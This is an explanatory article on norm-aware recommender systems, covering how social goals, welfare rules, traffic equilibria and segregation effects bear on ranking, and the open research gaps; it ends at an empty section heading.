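# Norm-aware recommender systems: weighing social goals alongside user preferences

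## What is a norm-aware recommender?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, products or routes for a particular user. Most rank items by estimating what the user will like or choose. A norm-aware recommender also accounts for stated norms or social goals, so its ranking depends partly on people other than the user. A route planner might rank cycling above driving because residents along the way want quiet nights. A newspaper might reserve space for political views that a reader seldom clicks on. Researchers also call these systems normative or socially responsible recommenders.

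### How an ordinary recommender works

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) describes the standard task in three steps: predict how relevant each item is to the user, sort the items by that prediction, and show the top of the list. The predictions are based on past behaviour. Some of it is explicit, such as a star rating or a like. More often it is implicit, such as a click or a purchase, and the system has to infer whether the user liked the item, since people sometimes buy things they turn out not to like.

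A common way to make the prediction is collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed before will agree again. GroupLens, an influential news recommender from 1994, worked like this, and Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, print a small table of ratings on which the method can be tried by hand. One user has given three items 3, 4 and 3 stars and has not rated a fourth or a fifth. Three other users have marks that match these exactly or miss by a single star. Two of them gave the fourth item 2 stars. For the fifth item there are two marks, a 5 and a 3. Averaging these neighbours predicts 2 stars for the fourth item and 4 for the fifth, so the fifth goes on top. (The table has one more user, who gave a single star where the first gave four, and whose opinion a sensible method would ignore.)

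Current systems replace the averaging with much more complex machine learning, but their output has the same form. A function *f(u, i)* assigns a number to each pair of user *u* and item *i*, and the system shows the items with the highest numbers. The formula doesn't specify what the number measures. Castells and Jannach point out that it can include the provider's profit as well as the value to the consumer. It can also include a social goal.

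Researchers mostly judge recommenders offline. They hide part of the recorded behaviour, train the system on the rest, and check how high it ranks the items that users really chose. Two accuracy measures come up constantly:

- **nDCG** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) compares a ranking with the ideal one, giving less credit to a relevant item the further down it stands, and runs from 0 to 1.
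- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the share of pairs, one clicked item and one unclicked, in which the clicked item has the higher score, so that guessing gets about 0.5.

Suppose a reader saw five articles and clicked only the one the recommender had ranked second. That article ranked above three of the four unclicked ones, so the AUC is 0.75. The nDCG is 1/log₂3, or about 0.63.

Both measures reward only agreement with recorded choices, so systems with similar scores can make very different recommendations. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (Kruse, Polignano and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet released the reading logs of 1.1 million users and 145 teams tried to predict the clicks. The winning system reached an AUC of 0.89 and the runner-up 0.88. The organisers then looked at which five articles each system would pick from a common pool of 250.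 The winner's picks were 42% general news and 5% entertainment, while the runner-up's were 4% and 36%. The pool was artificial, so these shares do not forecast a real front page. Still, an editor who chose between the two systems on accuracy alone would be choosing between very different mixes of news and entertainment because of a 0.01 difference in AUC.

### A journey by car or by bicycle

*A Vision for Socially Incentivised Recommendations* (Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example to show how a social goal can change a ranking. A user who owns a bicycle and a car wants to make a trip. They must arrive within 30 minutes, which is a hard constraint, so any option that takes longer is excluded. They would also rather avoid physical effort, which is a soft constraint, so an option that requires it loses some of its score but stays on the list. Both the car and the bicycle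 are fast enough, so the car ranks first on the user's preferences alone because it takes less effort.

But the trip also matters to other people. The destination neighbourhood has a noise problem, and a norm of driving less after certain hours has developed there. The local authority wants cleaner air and discourages car use at any hour. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the system should recommend cycling once it considers these wider goals.

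That conclusion also requires the wider goals together to outweigh the user's dislike of effort. The paper gives no numbers for this case, but in an invented example, the user's own score could be 0.8 for the car and 0.5 for the bicycle. The car could then lose 0.2 for working against the city's air target and another 0.2 for breaking the noise norm at night.

| | User's own score | Daytime (air target only) | Night (air target and noise norm) |
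|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At night the recommendation changes from the car to the bicycle. During the day the noise norm does not apply, so the system still recommends the car. With both penalties halved, it would recommend the car at night too. If the bicycle ride took 35 minutes, the system would not consider it, however large the penalties on driving. Taking the community into account therefore requires somebody to decide how much each goal weighs and when it applies.

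A wider goal can also change which options a recommender offers. In *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems*, Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues (2023) imagine navigation and flight recommenders that take environmental impact into account. They suggest that such a tool would naturally grow into a general mobility adviser, which might propose that someone travelling to a conference attend by video instead. They add that this is well beyond current technology and markets.

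### Preferences, welfare, norms and values

The journey contains several things that are easy to run together.

The user's dislike of effort is a preference. Recommenders usually infer preferences from users' choices rather than from direct questions. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences.

Welfare is how well off the recommendation leaves the user. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define it for outings as the enjoyment of the activity minus the time, money and effort spent getting there. In their example, someone follows an influencer's tip to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and leaves wishing they had gone to a café nearby. A system that learns from choices would count the visit as a success because the diner chose the restaurant freely. Whether the diner is better off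 also depends on the alternative. The dinner may have been better than staying at home but worse than the café, and Uğurel and Yabe propose a separate test for each comparison.

Social welfare extends the question to everyone affected, and it requires a stated rule for combining people's welfare. A plain sum would let a small convenience for many drivers outweigh the broken sleep of a few residents, whereas a rule that gives priority to the worst off might not.

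A norm is a rule or accepted pattern of behaviour in a community about what people ought or ought not to do. It need not be written down. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. Taylor and colleagues sort norms by where they come from and why people follow them. Obligations and prohibitions come from an authority, which usually punishes those who break them. Social commitments come from an agreement between the parties, and keeping one often brings a reward. Social codes carry neither reward nor punishment, and people follow them out of sympathy with those who benefit. The paper's example of a social code is recycling, and the noise norm seems to be another, as long as the neighbours merely expect quiet. If the council began to fine night drivers, it would become a prohibition,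 and a recommender might reasonably treat it as a hard constraint.

Values are the general standards that give reasons for norms. Public health is the reason for the air target, and residents' rest is the reason for the noise norm. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), an interdisciplinary synthesis, groups the values relevant to recommenders under usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse and safety, and describes tensions among them.

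These tensions also arise in the journey, since the user's freedom to travel as they please is itself a value and conflicts with social goals. Prem and colleagues argue that nobody can assess a norm without first making clear which values it serves. They add that commercial recommenders already follow unstated norms of a sort, such as maximising profit.

Researchers on social norms also use the term "descriptive norm" for what most people do, which can differ from what people think they ought to do. On some streets, for example, most residents drive home late, yet nearly all of them resent the noise. Collaborative filtering picks up the descriptive norm even if no one intends it to. A system trained on trips from such a street would learn that people similar to the user take the car. The rule about what people ought to do has to come from another source.

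*Classification of Normative Recommender Systems* (Heitz, 2023) defines a normative system as one that pursues a goal derived from values outside the recommender, whereas an ordinary system pursues a target score on a measure such as accuracy or click-through rate. Heitz uses "norm-aware" more narrowly than the journey example would suggest, for systems that incorporate democratic principles, such as social cohesion and the autonomy of citizens, and journalistic values, such as transparency and diversity of opinion. This description suits news recommenders but hardly applies to route planners. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) adopts a broader definition that covers any practice of building societal norms and values into the recommender pipeline, which can include a route planner that takes traffic noise into account.

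Whether a recommender that varies its list is norm-aware depends on the purpose of the variety. Castells and Jannach recommend that a streaming service mix its genres because a viewer's mood changes from day to day and is hard to guess, so the variety serves the viewer. A newspaper may use the same algorithm to mix political viewpoints because citizens need to hear one another, and this different purpose changes what would count as success.

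### Avoiding harm and doing good

A platform can treat a social goal as a limit on its main business or as its main purpose. Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, illustrate the difference with two social media platforms. The first ranks posts to maximise engagement (observed use such as clicks and comments). Its algorithm promotes controversial and even hateful posts because they draw many comments. This harms the platform's reputation, so its operators add measures that limit such posts to some extent. Jannach and colleagues class this as avoiding harm. The second platform is founded to reduce polarisation, so it balances content from different political viewpoints. It can still make money, and the balance may even be what attracts its users.

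The field of application does not determine which approach a platform takes. An online shop can have a social purpose if its recommender favours sustainable products. Jannach and colleagues concede that the two approaches often overlap, and an outsider may be unable to tell them apart, since both platforms could show the same feed on a given day. The difference should become visible when the social goal starts to cost money, because only the first platform has a reason to do the minimum.

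Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, make a similar distinction and add a case that needs no such trade-off. Some social benefits come from serving all users well. For example, a music service that matches listeners to their more specific tastes and relies less on popularity may give more artists an audience. In other cases, designers add a social objective alongside the user's needs or use it to constrain the main objective. Some systems have social benefit as their general objective, such as recommenders for saving energy or widening access to capital.

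The journey planner could sit anywhere on this range. A commercial navigation app that stops sending cars down one residential street at night limits a harm. A city's own travel app, built to move trips from cars to bicycles, has a social purpose. Both are norm-aware, but neither can ignore the user's preferences altogether and still be a recommender. Jannach and colleagues do not count MYCIN, an early medical program that advised on antibiotics, as a recommender system because it did not consider the doctor's or the patient's preferences. By the same reasoning, an app that told everyone to cycle would be a public information campaign rather than a recommender.

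### From a workshop paper to a research community

Taylor and colleagues presented their paper in Montreal in May 2019, at a workshop on responsible artificial intelligence agents. The paper lists research gaps and sketches an architecture that draws on the goals of individuals, groups and the wider system. It reports no experiments, and nobody had built the system it describes.

Researchers in this area gained a regular workshop on normative design in September 2023, when *NORMalize* (Vrijenhoek, Michiels et al., 2023) was held at the main conference on recommender systems in Singapore. The organisers wanted a mostly technical audience to practise normative thinking, which means asking what a system should be like instead of measuring what it does. In one planned exercise, small groups would divide a hundred points among competing values for a service such as YouTube or Spotify, with each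 member representing a different stakeholder (a person or group affected by the recommendations).

The workshop returned in 2024 and again in Prague in September 2025. Its organisers, Michiels, Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2025), write in *NORMalize 2025* that normative thinking helps designers argue for particular norms in a particular system, given its goals and surroundings, but does not produce a general design standard for recommenders.

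In 2024, Jannach and colleagues called for research on problems that matter to society and less effort on small gains in accuracy on film and shopping data. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) urged a move from narrow optimisation towards the values of users and society. Ekstrand and colleagues objected that designers who pursue the social good usually pursue their own idea of it, and argued that the people a recommender affects should help design it.

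In some of the newest work, the operator chooses the goal. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) proposes a lightweight method that lets a platform, such as a news publisher with a public mission, steer its recommendations as a whole towards goals like fairness, diversity or editorial values while keeping them personalized.

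## Why is it not enough to give each user what they prefer?

A recommender could predict every choice correctly and still leave people worse off. Users sometimes choose things they later regret. Even when they choose well for themselves, their choices can harm other people. Some outcomes, such as rich and poor residents eating in different places, can't be seen in one user's recommendations, only across a whole population. These problems need different remedies.

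### Choices that leave the chooser worse off

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) uses the term "functional misalignment" for the gap between the behaviour recommenders optimise, such as clicks and viewing time, and what people want, need or value. Such a system works as its designers intended, but it relies on quick reactions, which are a poor guide to what people would want on reflection. Later training also uses these reactions, which can widen the gap. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi give the example of a user who picks sugary snacks over fruit. Recommending snacks satisfies the preference the system can observe, but the user may also care about their health, and now has a temptation to resist.

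The gap is easier to put into numbers for outings, because nobody gets back the time and money spent on travel. Uğurel and Yabe write the net utility of an outing as

*U = V − C + ε*

where *V* is the enjoyment of the activity, *C* is the cost of getting there in time and money, and *ε* is a random term for everything the model leaves out. Ordinary recommenders rank by something close to *V* and know little about *C*. Uğurel and Yabe propose two tests that a suggestion could have to pass before the user sees it:

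- **Positive utility probability**: the chance that *U* is at least zero must reach a threshold *α*.
- **Regret minimisation**: the expected regret, meaning the gap in utility between this option and the best one, must not exceed a cap.

The system applies one of these tests, then ranks as usual the options that pass. If none pass, it makes no recommendation and the user chooses alone.

The diner from the previous section can choose between a highly rated restaurant across town and a nearby café. With invented numbers, the restaurant offers 0.9 in enjoyment minus 0.6 for travel, a net utility of 0.3, while the café offers 0.6 minus 0.1, or 0.5. An ordinary recommender puts the restaurant first because its enjoyment is higher. If the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5, the restaurant has a 73% chance of being worth the trip, which passes a threshold of 60%. But its expected regret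 is 0.2, so a system with a cap of 0.1 would suggest the café instead. If heavy traffic raised the amount subtracted for travel to 1.0, the chance would drop to 42% and the restaurant would fail both tests.

Uğurel and Yabe describe regret as a comparison with what users would have found on their own, but their formula uses the best option available. In their simulation, the recommender compares only the candidates it would have shown anyway, so the test cannot account for a good place that only the user knows about.

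The researchers tested the idea in simulation because nobody can observe how an evening would have gone without the recommendation. In the simulation, 250 synthetic travellers all drive in a grid city, so they slow each other down. After work, each traveller picks a type of activity, sees a suggestion, and accepts it with a probability that depends partly on their trust in platforms and their taste for independence. The recommender learns from feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measure the results on day 60. They also ran an "oracle" that has access to everyone's true tastes and travel costs. The table gives averages over five runs.

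| | Mean net utility | Trips with negative utility | Suggestions withheld | Travellers worse off than without a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Probability test, *α* = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Regret cap | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

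The ordinary recommender harmed almost as many travellers as it helped (43.8%). Its average gain over no recommender was 0.037, smaller than the variation between runs, so it may not have helped the average traveller. Both tests closed about half of the gap between the ordinary recommender and the oracle, and reduced the share of travellers harmed by about a fifth. Uğurel and Yabe write that the tests closed two-thirds of the gap, but the figures in their table give 49% and 53%.

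The benefit depended on how people make decisions. The filtered recommendations most helped travellers who take the first option that seems good enough and those who weigh losses more heavily than gains. Travellers who carefully maximise their own utility did worse with the ordinary recommender than with none, probably because they were already choosing well. With the filters, they did slightly better than with no recommender.

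Stricter tests were not always better. If *p* is the probability that some option passes, *μ* the average utility of the suggestions that pass, and *U₀* the average utility of people's own choices, then expected welfare is *pμ + (1 − p)U₀*. A stricter test increases *μ* but lowers *p*, so more people are left to their own choices. At *α* = 0.9 the system withheld every suggestion. The best regret cap was loose, at the 95th percentile of the regrets expected under the ordinary recommender.

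These results probably overstate how well the recommender would work in practice, because it estimates travel costs with the same formula that determines them in the simulation. Real people's costs may not follow that formula.

### A thousand drivers and two roads

Even a recommender that judged each user's welfare perfectly could do harm, because one user's choice can make others worse off. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 × (drivers on it / 1,000) minutes, or 6 minutes with 100 drivers on it and 60 minutes with all 1,000.

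An app that gives each driver the fastest route will send them all down the short road, because it takes less than 60 minutes as long as anyone is still on the wide one. Everyone then needs 60 minutes. This is a Wardrop equilibrium, which *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) describes as traffic in which users choose minimum-cost routes. The social optimum instead minimises the total cost of travel. If a share *s* of the drivers takes the short road, the average time is

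60(1 − *s*) + 60*s*²

which is lowest at *s* = ½. With 500 drivers on each road, the average is 45 minutes.

The best split is even because one more driver joining the 500 on the short road would save 30 minutes but delay each of the others by 0.06 minutes, or 30 minutes in total. Each driver after that would save less time than they add to the others' trips.

The even split leaves half of the drivers with a 60-minute trip and the other half with a 30-minute one. No one is worse off than in the jam, where everybody needed 60 minutes. But a diverted driver could halve their time by ignoring the app, and persuading drivers not to do so is a separate problem. Game theorists call recommendations a correlated equilibrium if no one has an incentive to disobey as long as others follow theirs. That concept doesn't help here because the short road never takes more than 60 minutes, so a driver never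 loses time by switching to it. If drivers accepted a trip six minutes longer than the alternative, the app could divert about 100 of them, and the average would only fall to 54.6 minutes.

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the selfish outcome to the best one. In the example it is 60/45, or 4/3. According to *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), this is the highest value possible when congestion grows linearly with traffic, so many road networks have less to gain.

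Results for real cities are mixed. In *Algorithmic Navigation Reduces Route Diversity and Amplifies Emissions Inequality in Cities*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues call the collective impact of navigation services unclear, since they benefit the user but can cause chaos by sending too many vehicles down the same few roads. Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) review several simulations in *The urban impact of AI*. In one of Salt Lake City, Google Maps cut travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% on average. In one of Milan, emissions rose when very few or nearly all drivers used navigation, and fell when about half did. In another study, routes chosen to reduce pollution in congested traffic cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 13%, but they increased people's exposure to these gases by 20% and travel times by 28%, and concentrated more vehicles downtown.

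Readers and listeners affect each other through the data they leave behind. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies how this affects people with unusual tastes. Collaborative filtering typically compresses a large table of ratings into a few strong patterns. Suppose 90 readers like the same ten bestsellers and 10 other readers like the same ten obscure books. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the number of readers times the number of books, which is 30 for the bestsellers and 10 for the obscure books. A system that keeps only the strongest pattern will predict that the ten unusual readers have no interest in any book, including the ones they like. Real systems keep more than one pattern but still drop the weakest.

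Fans of bestsellers can prevent this by deliberately interacting with obscure books. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had already engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The researchers also used data from the book site Goodreads to simulate a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books boosted ten niche titles. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, it would be hard to recruit so many people for a real campaign.

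### Effects that only a group can have

Suppose four colleagues eat lunch out four days a week, each always at the same café and no two at the same one. A recommender then sends all of them to the same two cafés, two days at each. Each colleague now eats at two cafés instead of one, but the group as a whole eats at two instead of four. Anyone who looked at only one colleague's lunches would conclude that the recommender had increased variety.

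Mauro and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation built on check-ins by 1,083 people in New York. Simulated residents follow a recommendation with some probability and otherwise choose for themselves, and the recommender retrains every week on the resulting visits. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all venues get equal numbers of visits and rises as a few venues get a larger share. When everyone followed recommendations from MultiVAE, a deep-learning recommender, the average person's Gini fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, so people spread their visits more evenly. But the Gini for the city as a whole rose by about 47% to 0.7.

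All the algorithms spread each person's visits more evenly across venues, but their effects on concentration across the city differed. ItemKNN, which recommends venues that share visitors with the places someone already goes, reduced it by about 7%. UserKNN, which recommends places visited by similar people, increased it sharply.

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, built a more realistic version. They used location data from phones in four American metropolitan areas, limited how far people travel and how many customers a venue can take, and ran the simulation for about three years. They also measured whom people share restaurants with. Their segregation index is 0 for someone who spends equal time around all four income groups, and 1 for someone who only ever meets one. (Income here means the typical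 income of a person's neighbourhood.) The results for Boston, where the index for people's real visits was 0.291, were:

| What the algorithm relies on | Accuracy (nDCG) | Segregation | Venues left without visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own most-visited places | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Similar venues (ItemKNN) | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Similar people (UserKNN) | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
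| Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |

The most accurate algorithm segregated people most, in Boston and in the other three areas. It is accurate because people tend to return to familiar places, and recommending those places keeps them among the same people. Geography does not make this much segregation inevitable, since the segregation index fell to 0.163 when the simulated residents of Boston picked at random among the venues within reach.

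But the algorithms that mixed people best did so by gathering them at the same venues, which left many other venues empty. Retraining accounted for more than half of the loss of venues in every area and with every algorithm. A restaurant with no recent visits disappears from the training data, so the system stops recommending it and it gets no more visits. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods were the most likely to disappear, and those in poorer neighbourhoods were somewhat more likely to disappear than others.

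The two simulations agree that ItemKNN is better for small venues than UserKNN, although they share two authors and some of their design. Weng and colleagues' main results also assume that residents follow the recommender on every food trip, which real people don't do. However, the algorithms ranked the same by segregation in Boston when only a quarter of trips followed the recommendations. The researchers also cite a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the reverse of the usual simulated pattern, with less variety for each listener and more across all listeners. Recommendations can therefore increase individual variety while reducing collective variety, or the reverse, depending on the algorithm and the setting.

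Opinions can cluster in a similar way. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models a user's opinion on each topic as a number between −1 and 1. At every step, a user's new opinion mixes their original opinion with those of their friends and of the content creator they have just seen. Creators' opinions also drift towards those of their audience. A recommender that always picks the creators closest to the user's opinion produces tight clusters of users around creators.

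The proposed alternative recommends creators whose opinions are close to the average opinion of the user and everyone within *d* steps in the social network. For a user at 0.8 whose three friends are at 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the system recommends a creator near 0.8 when *d* = 0 and near 0.4 when *d* = 1. In simulations with 600 users and 50 creators, *d* = 6 broke up the clusters but made users much less satisfied, while *d* = 3 removed most of the clustering and kept satisfaction high.

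The model defines satisfaction as closeness between the user's opinion and the content, so recommending a more distant creator lowers satisfaction by definition. It leaves out readers who enjoy a good argument from the other side. Schüepp and colleagues also ran the model on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, but they had to invent the users' opinions. The model shows how clusters could form, but only experiments on real feeds can measure how much recommenders contribute to them.

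### Sum, product or the worst off?

The road example and the opinion model both rank outcomes by an average. A sum would give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed. Other rules can lead to different recommendations, even in very small cases.

*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) studies services such as dating apps, where a match requires interest from both sides. In its smallest example, two candidates, A and B, both want to meet the same person, who sees them in a ranked list. This person always looks at the first candidate and has a 50% chance of looking at the second. If they look, they will certainly like A, and will like B with a slightly lower probability, say 0.8. Each candidate's utility is their chance of a match. If A is always listed first, A's utility is 1 and B's is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

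Tomita and Yokoyama compare this with a list that puts each candidate first half of the time. Adding the list that is best for the worse-off candidate gives three options:

| How often A comes first | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Product | Worse-off candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.00 | 0.40 | **1.40** | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half of the time | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.35 | **0.45** | 0.60 |
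| A third of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 | **0.67** |

Each rule leads to a different list. The sum of the utilities, which is the expected number of matches, is highest when A always comes first, even if B were only slightly less popular. The product of the utilities, known as Nash welfare, is highest when A and B take equal turns in first place. Maximising the utility of the worse-off candidate means putting B first two-thirds of the time, to make up for B being less popular.

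Equal turns are also the only arrangement without envy, meaning that neither candidate would do better with the other's places in the list. When A always comes first, B would get 0.8 from A's places instead of 0.4. When B comes first two-thirds of the time, A would get 0.83 from B's places instead of 0.67.

Tomita and Yokoyama also define rules that compromise between the sum and the product. These maximise the sum of (1/*α*)*U^α* over the candidates, with *α* between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the threshold *α* above). At *α* = 1 this is the ordinary sum, and as *α* approaches 0 it gives the same list as the product. In the example, *α* = ½ would put A first two-thirds of the time.

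In a larger market, fairness can reduce the number of matches only slightly. The researchers simulated a market with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, where everyone was equally popular overall. Maximising the sum gave 136.4 expected matches and, on the larger side, about 20 pairs in which one person envied the other. Maximising the product gave 136.0 expected matches and almost no envy. When some people were much more popular than others, most methods produced fewer matches and more envy, but maximising the product still resulted in only two or three pairs with envy on the larger side, on average.

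The rules also give different results for the two roads. The even split is clearly better by total travel time. But the longest trip takes 60 minutes both in the jam and in the split, so a rule based only on the worst-off driver gives no reason to divert anyone. If the app alternated the drivers from day to day, everyone would average 45 minutes and the split would be better under this rule too.

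### Recommenders as social planners

All these rules start from a number for each person's welfare, and recommenders usually get that number from preferences. Milano and colleagues argue that this places recommenders in neoclassical welfare economics, which treats people as rational and equates their welfare with the satisfaction of their preferences. Judging a recommender by how well it predicts users' choices comes close to relying on revealed preference. Multistakeholder recommendation extends the same approach to more people by trading off the interests of users, providers such as hotels or musicians, the platform, and society. The recommender then acts as a social planner, because it influences how much each party gains from the platform.

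The main example is Spotify, which pools subscription fees and divides them among artists by number of streams. Suppose two subscribers pay 10 euros each, and one plays a star 90 times while the other plays a niche band 10 times. If we ignore Spotify's own share, the band gets a tenth of the pool, or 2 euros, although its fan paid 10. So changing what the recommender plays also changes which kinds of music can provide a living for artists.

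One objection to this way of thinking is that a "user" in the system may not be a person. A family that shares a Netflix account has a single set of recorded preferences that belongs to none of its members, so satisfying those preferences may not make anyone better off. Another objection is that nobody can list everyone whom a recommendation affects. Milano and colleagues answer that shared accounts are just as much of a problem for recommenders that serve only the user. They concede that the second problem probably has no general solution, and ask designers to state whom they counted and why, so that others can challenge the choice.

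People also belong to several groups at once. The driver in the journey example is a user, but also a resident who breathes the city's air. A designer could keep the groups separate to avoid counting anyone twice, but Milano and colleagues point out that this would generally rule out modelling conflicts between individual and collective interests, which is the reason for including society.

The groups' interests are also hard to compare, since a system may measure them in clicks for users and in sales for providers. Milano and colleagues reply that a user-centred system only hides this comparison. For instance, online shops often push less popular products to clear a large catalogue, which serves the shops' interest even though the stated objective doesn't include it. The choice of rule also matters, because doubling the scale on which one party's welfare is measured can change which option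 has the highest sum of welfare, but never which has the highest product.

The most serious objection concerns preferences themselves, which can be incoherent or misinformed, as with the snacks. Economists call such preferences "dirty". A designer could try to work out what users would want if they had the facts right, but this could be called paternalistic, and recommenders rarely have the information needed. Worse, recommendations shape preferences. If a system gets people to like what it shows them and then shows them more of it, it satisfies their preferences and, by this definition, increases their welfare.

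Milano and colleagues reply that these difficulties affect all recommenders. Every way of presenting options influences choices, and digital markets could not work without some way of narrowing the options down. They recommend auditing, monitoring and explanations that let users question what the system has inferred about them. This is a fair defence of the multistakeholder approach against the user-centred one, which has the same flaws and leaves out more people's interests. It does not show that satisfying preferences makes people better off, a question they leave to further research.

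They also limit their analysis to utility because designers find it easier to build in. Their fuller scheme separates effects on people's utility from effects on their rights, such as the right to privacy. None of the rules above covers rights.

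## Which gaps in research and evaluation stand in the way?

Building a norm-aware recommender takes more than choosing a rule for combining people's welfare. In 2019, Taylor and colleagues reviewed selected research on norms, recommenders and incentives and listed eight open questions. Later work has made progress on several of them, mostly for one goal or one level of a community at a time. This progress is hard to measure because the standard tests of recommenders measure how well recommendations match users' past choices, not how they affect other people.

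### Representing and enforcing norms

Two of the eight questions concern the norms themselves: how to represent them formally when the levels of a community have conflicting goals, and how to enforce them across those levels.

A formal description of a norm has to cover more than the rule. Taylor and colleagues write that it can also state who must comply, who benefits, where the norm applies, which exceptions go unpunished, and what rewards or punishments follow. For the noise norm in the journey example, the rule might be to avoid driving through the neighbourhood after 10 pm. It would apply to all drivers except ambulance crews, benefit the residents and carry no fine. By 2019, researchers could write such norms in formal logic, and one framework allowed a national government to check whether a local council complied with its norms. But a district may want to push traffic into the next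 district, at that district's expense. A compliance check might detect that conflict, but a route planner would still have to choose a route.

*Informfully Recommenders*, a software framework for building and testing norm-aware recommenders, uses a simpler representation. An editor specifies a target distribution, the mix of item types that recommendations should show, such as 50 mentions of party A for every 50 of party B. An algorithm can use this distribution directly, but it cannot represent exceptions or a second authority's demand for a different mix.

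Someone also has to turn values into a specification. In *Project HERMES*, researchers at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies asked groups with a stake in a recommender to rank 31 values. They then used a hierarchy that leads from values to norms, then to design requirements and technical solutions. Business stakeholders emphasised organisational goals, outsiders emphasised users' well-being, and developers preferred values that they could put into operation, such as accuracy. The method exposes these conflicts, but people still have to resolve them.

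To enforce norms, Taylor and colleagues suggested using influential members of the community, along with rewards and punishments that adapt to people's behaviour. Penalties that rise or fall with the offender's response had already proved effective in systems of interacting software agents. Jannach and colleagues later published a non-exhaustive survey of recommenders with social purposes, and none of their examples punishes users who ignore a norm. The law does enforce some norms, but mostly against platforms. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to tell users the main criteria behind their recommendations but does not penalise users who ignore them.

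### Constraints, side effects and accountability

A recommender that serves several levels may face constraints it cannot satisfy together. Suppose a city closes its main road to cars at night and a borough closes the side streets. A route planner that treats both rules as hard constraints has no route left for a driver, so somebody must decide which level can overrule the other.

Burke and colleagues describe standard ways to trade off the interests of different stakeholders. A designer can add up weighted measures, or turn some into hard or soft constraints. They illustrate the trade-off with a simulated recommender that favours profitable items. If it considers only items with a predicted rating above 4.9, it has few profitable ones to choose from. If it accepts anything above 3.0, customers reject too many of its suggestions. Profit is highest at a threshold of 4.5. This is an easier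 problem than the one Taylor and colleagues posed, because neither the seller nor the customers can overrule the other.

Side effects can also cross levels. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an app that relieves congestion in one area and thereby encourages more people to drive. Measuring only travel time could miss this effect, as in the example of the two roads from the previous section. Suppose the faster trips under the best split attract 200 more drivers, which puts 20% more cars on the city's roads. If they all take the wide road, the average trip rises only from 45 to 47.5 minutes, so the app still looks like a success compared with the original 60.

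Simulations have become the main tool for studying such effects. Besides the simulations of restaurant visits described above, Jannach and colleagues cite one that helps officials plan personalised tourism advertising without overcrowding popular places. Each simulation covers only the side effects its designers thought of, and there is still no general method for finding others.

Accountability also remains an open question. Taylor and colleagues wanted recommendations that others could audit, justifications that cover possible unintended outcomes, and even some guarantee that the recommendations would help to achieve the social aim. Publishing the source code does little to meet these demands. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommender, explains that a system's behaviour depends on data and settings that the code does not contain, and that outsiders cannot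 confirm that the published code is the code that runs. Burke and colleagues warn that openness also carries a risk, because creators could use detailed information about a recommender to manipulate it.

### Explanations, incentives and acceptance

The last three questions concern persuading people to follow recommendations that are not the best for them personally. A system needs a rationale that includes the social benefits and drawbacks, suitable incentives, and a way to find out whether people followed its recommendations.

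Burke and colleagues point out that different stakeholders need different explanations. They suggest that a system might also need a "meta-explanation" of how it resolved the tensions between them. They say that explanations for item providers have been studied very little, and general explanations for everyone even less.

Another incentive is persuasive presentation, which Jannach and colleagues cite in recommenders that encourage energy saving and greener travel. Taylor and colleagues considered a wider range of incentives, including vouchers and social approval, and expected that a system would have to learn what motivates each person as their circumstances change.

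Tracking acceptance is hard because someone can tap "cycle" and then take the car. Even reliable tracking would not show the recommendation's effect. In a hypothetical example from Burke and colleagues, a school counts a click on recommended study material as acceptance and correlates each student's acceptance rate with their final grade. Diligent students might both click more and get better grades, so a strong correlation would not prove that the recommendations helped. Likewise, people who accept a suggestion to cycle might have cycled anyway.

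### Why logged choices cannot show a social effect

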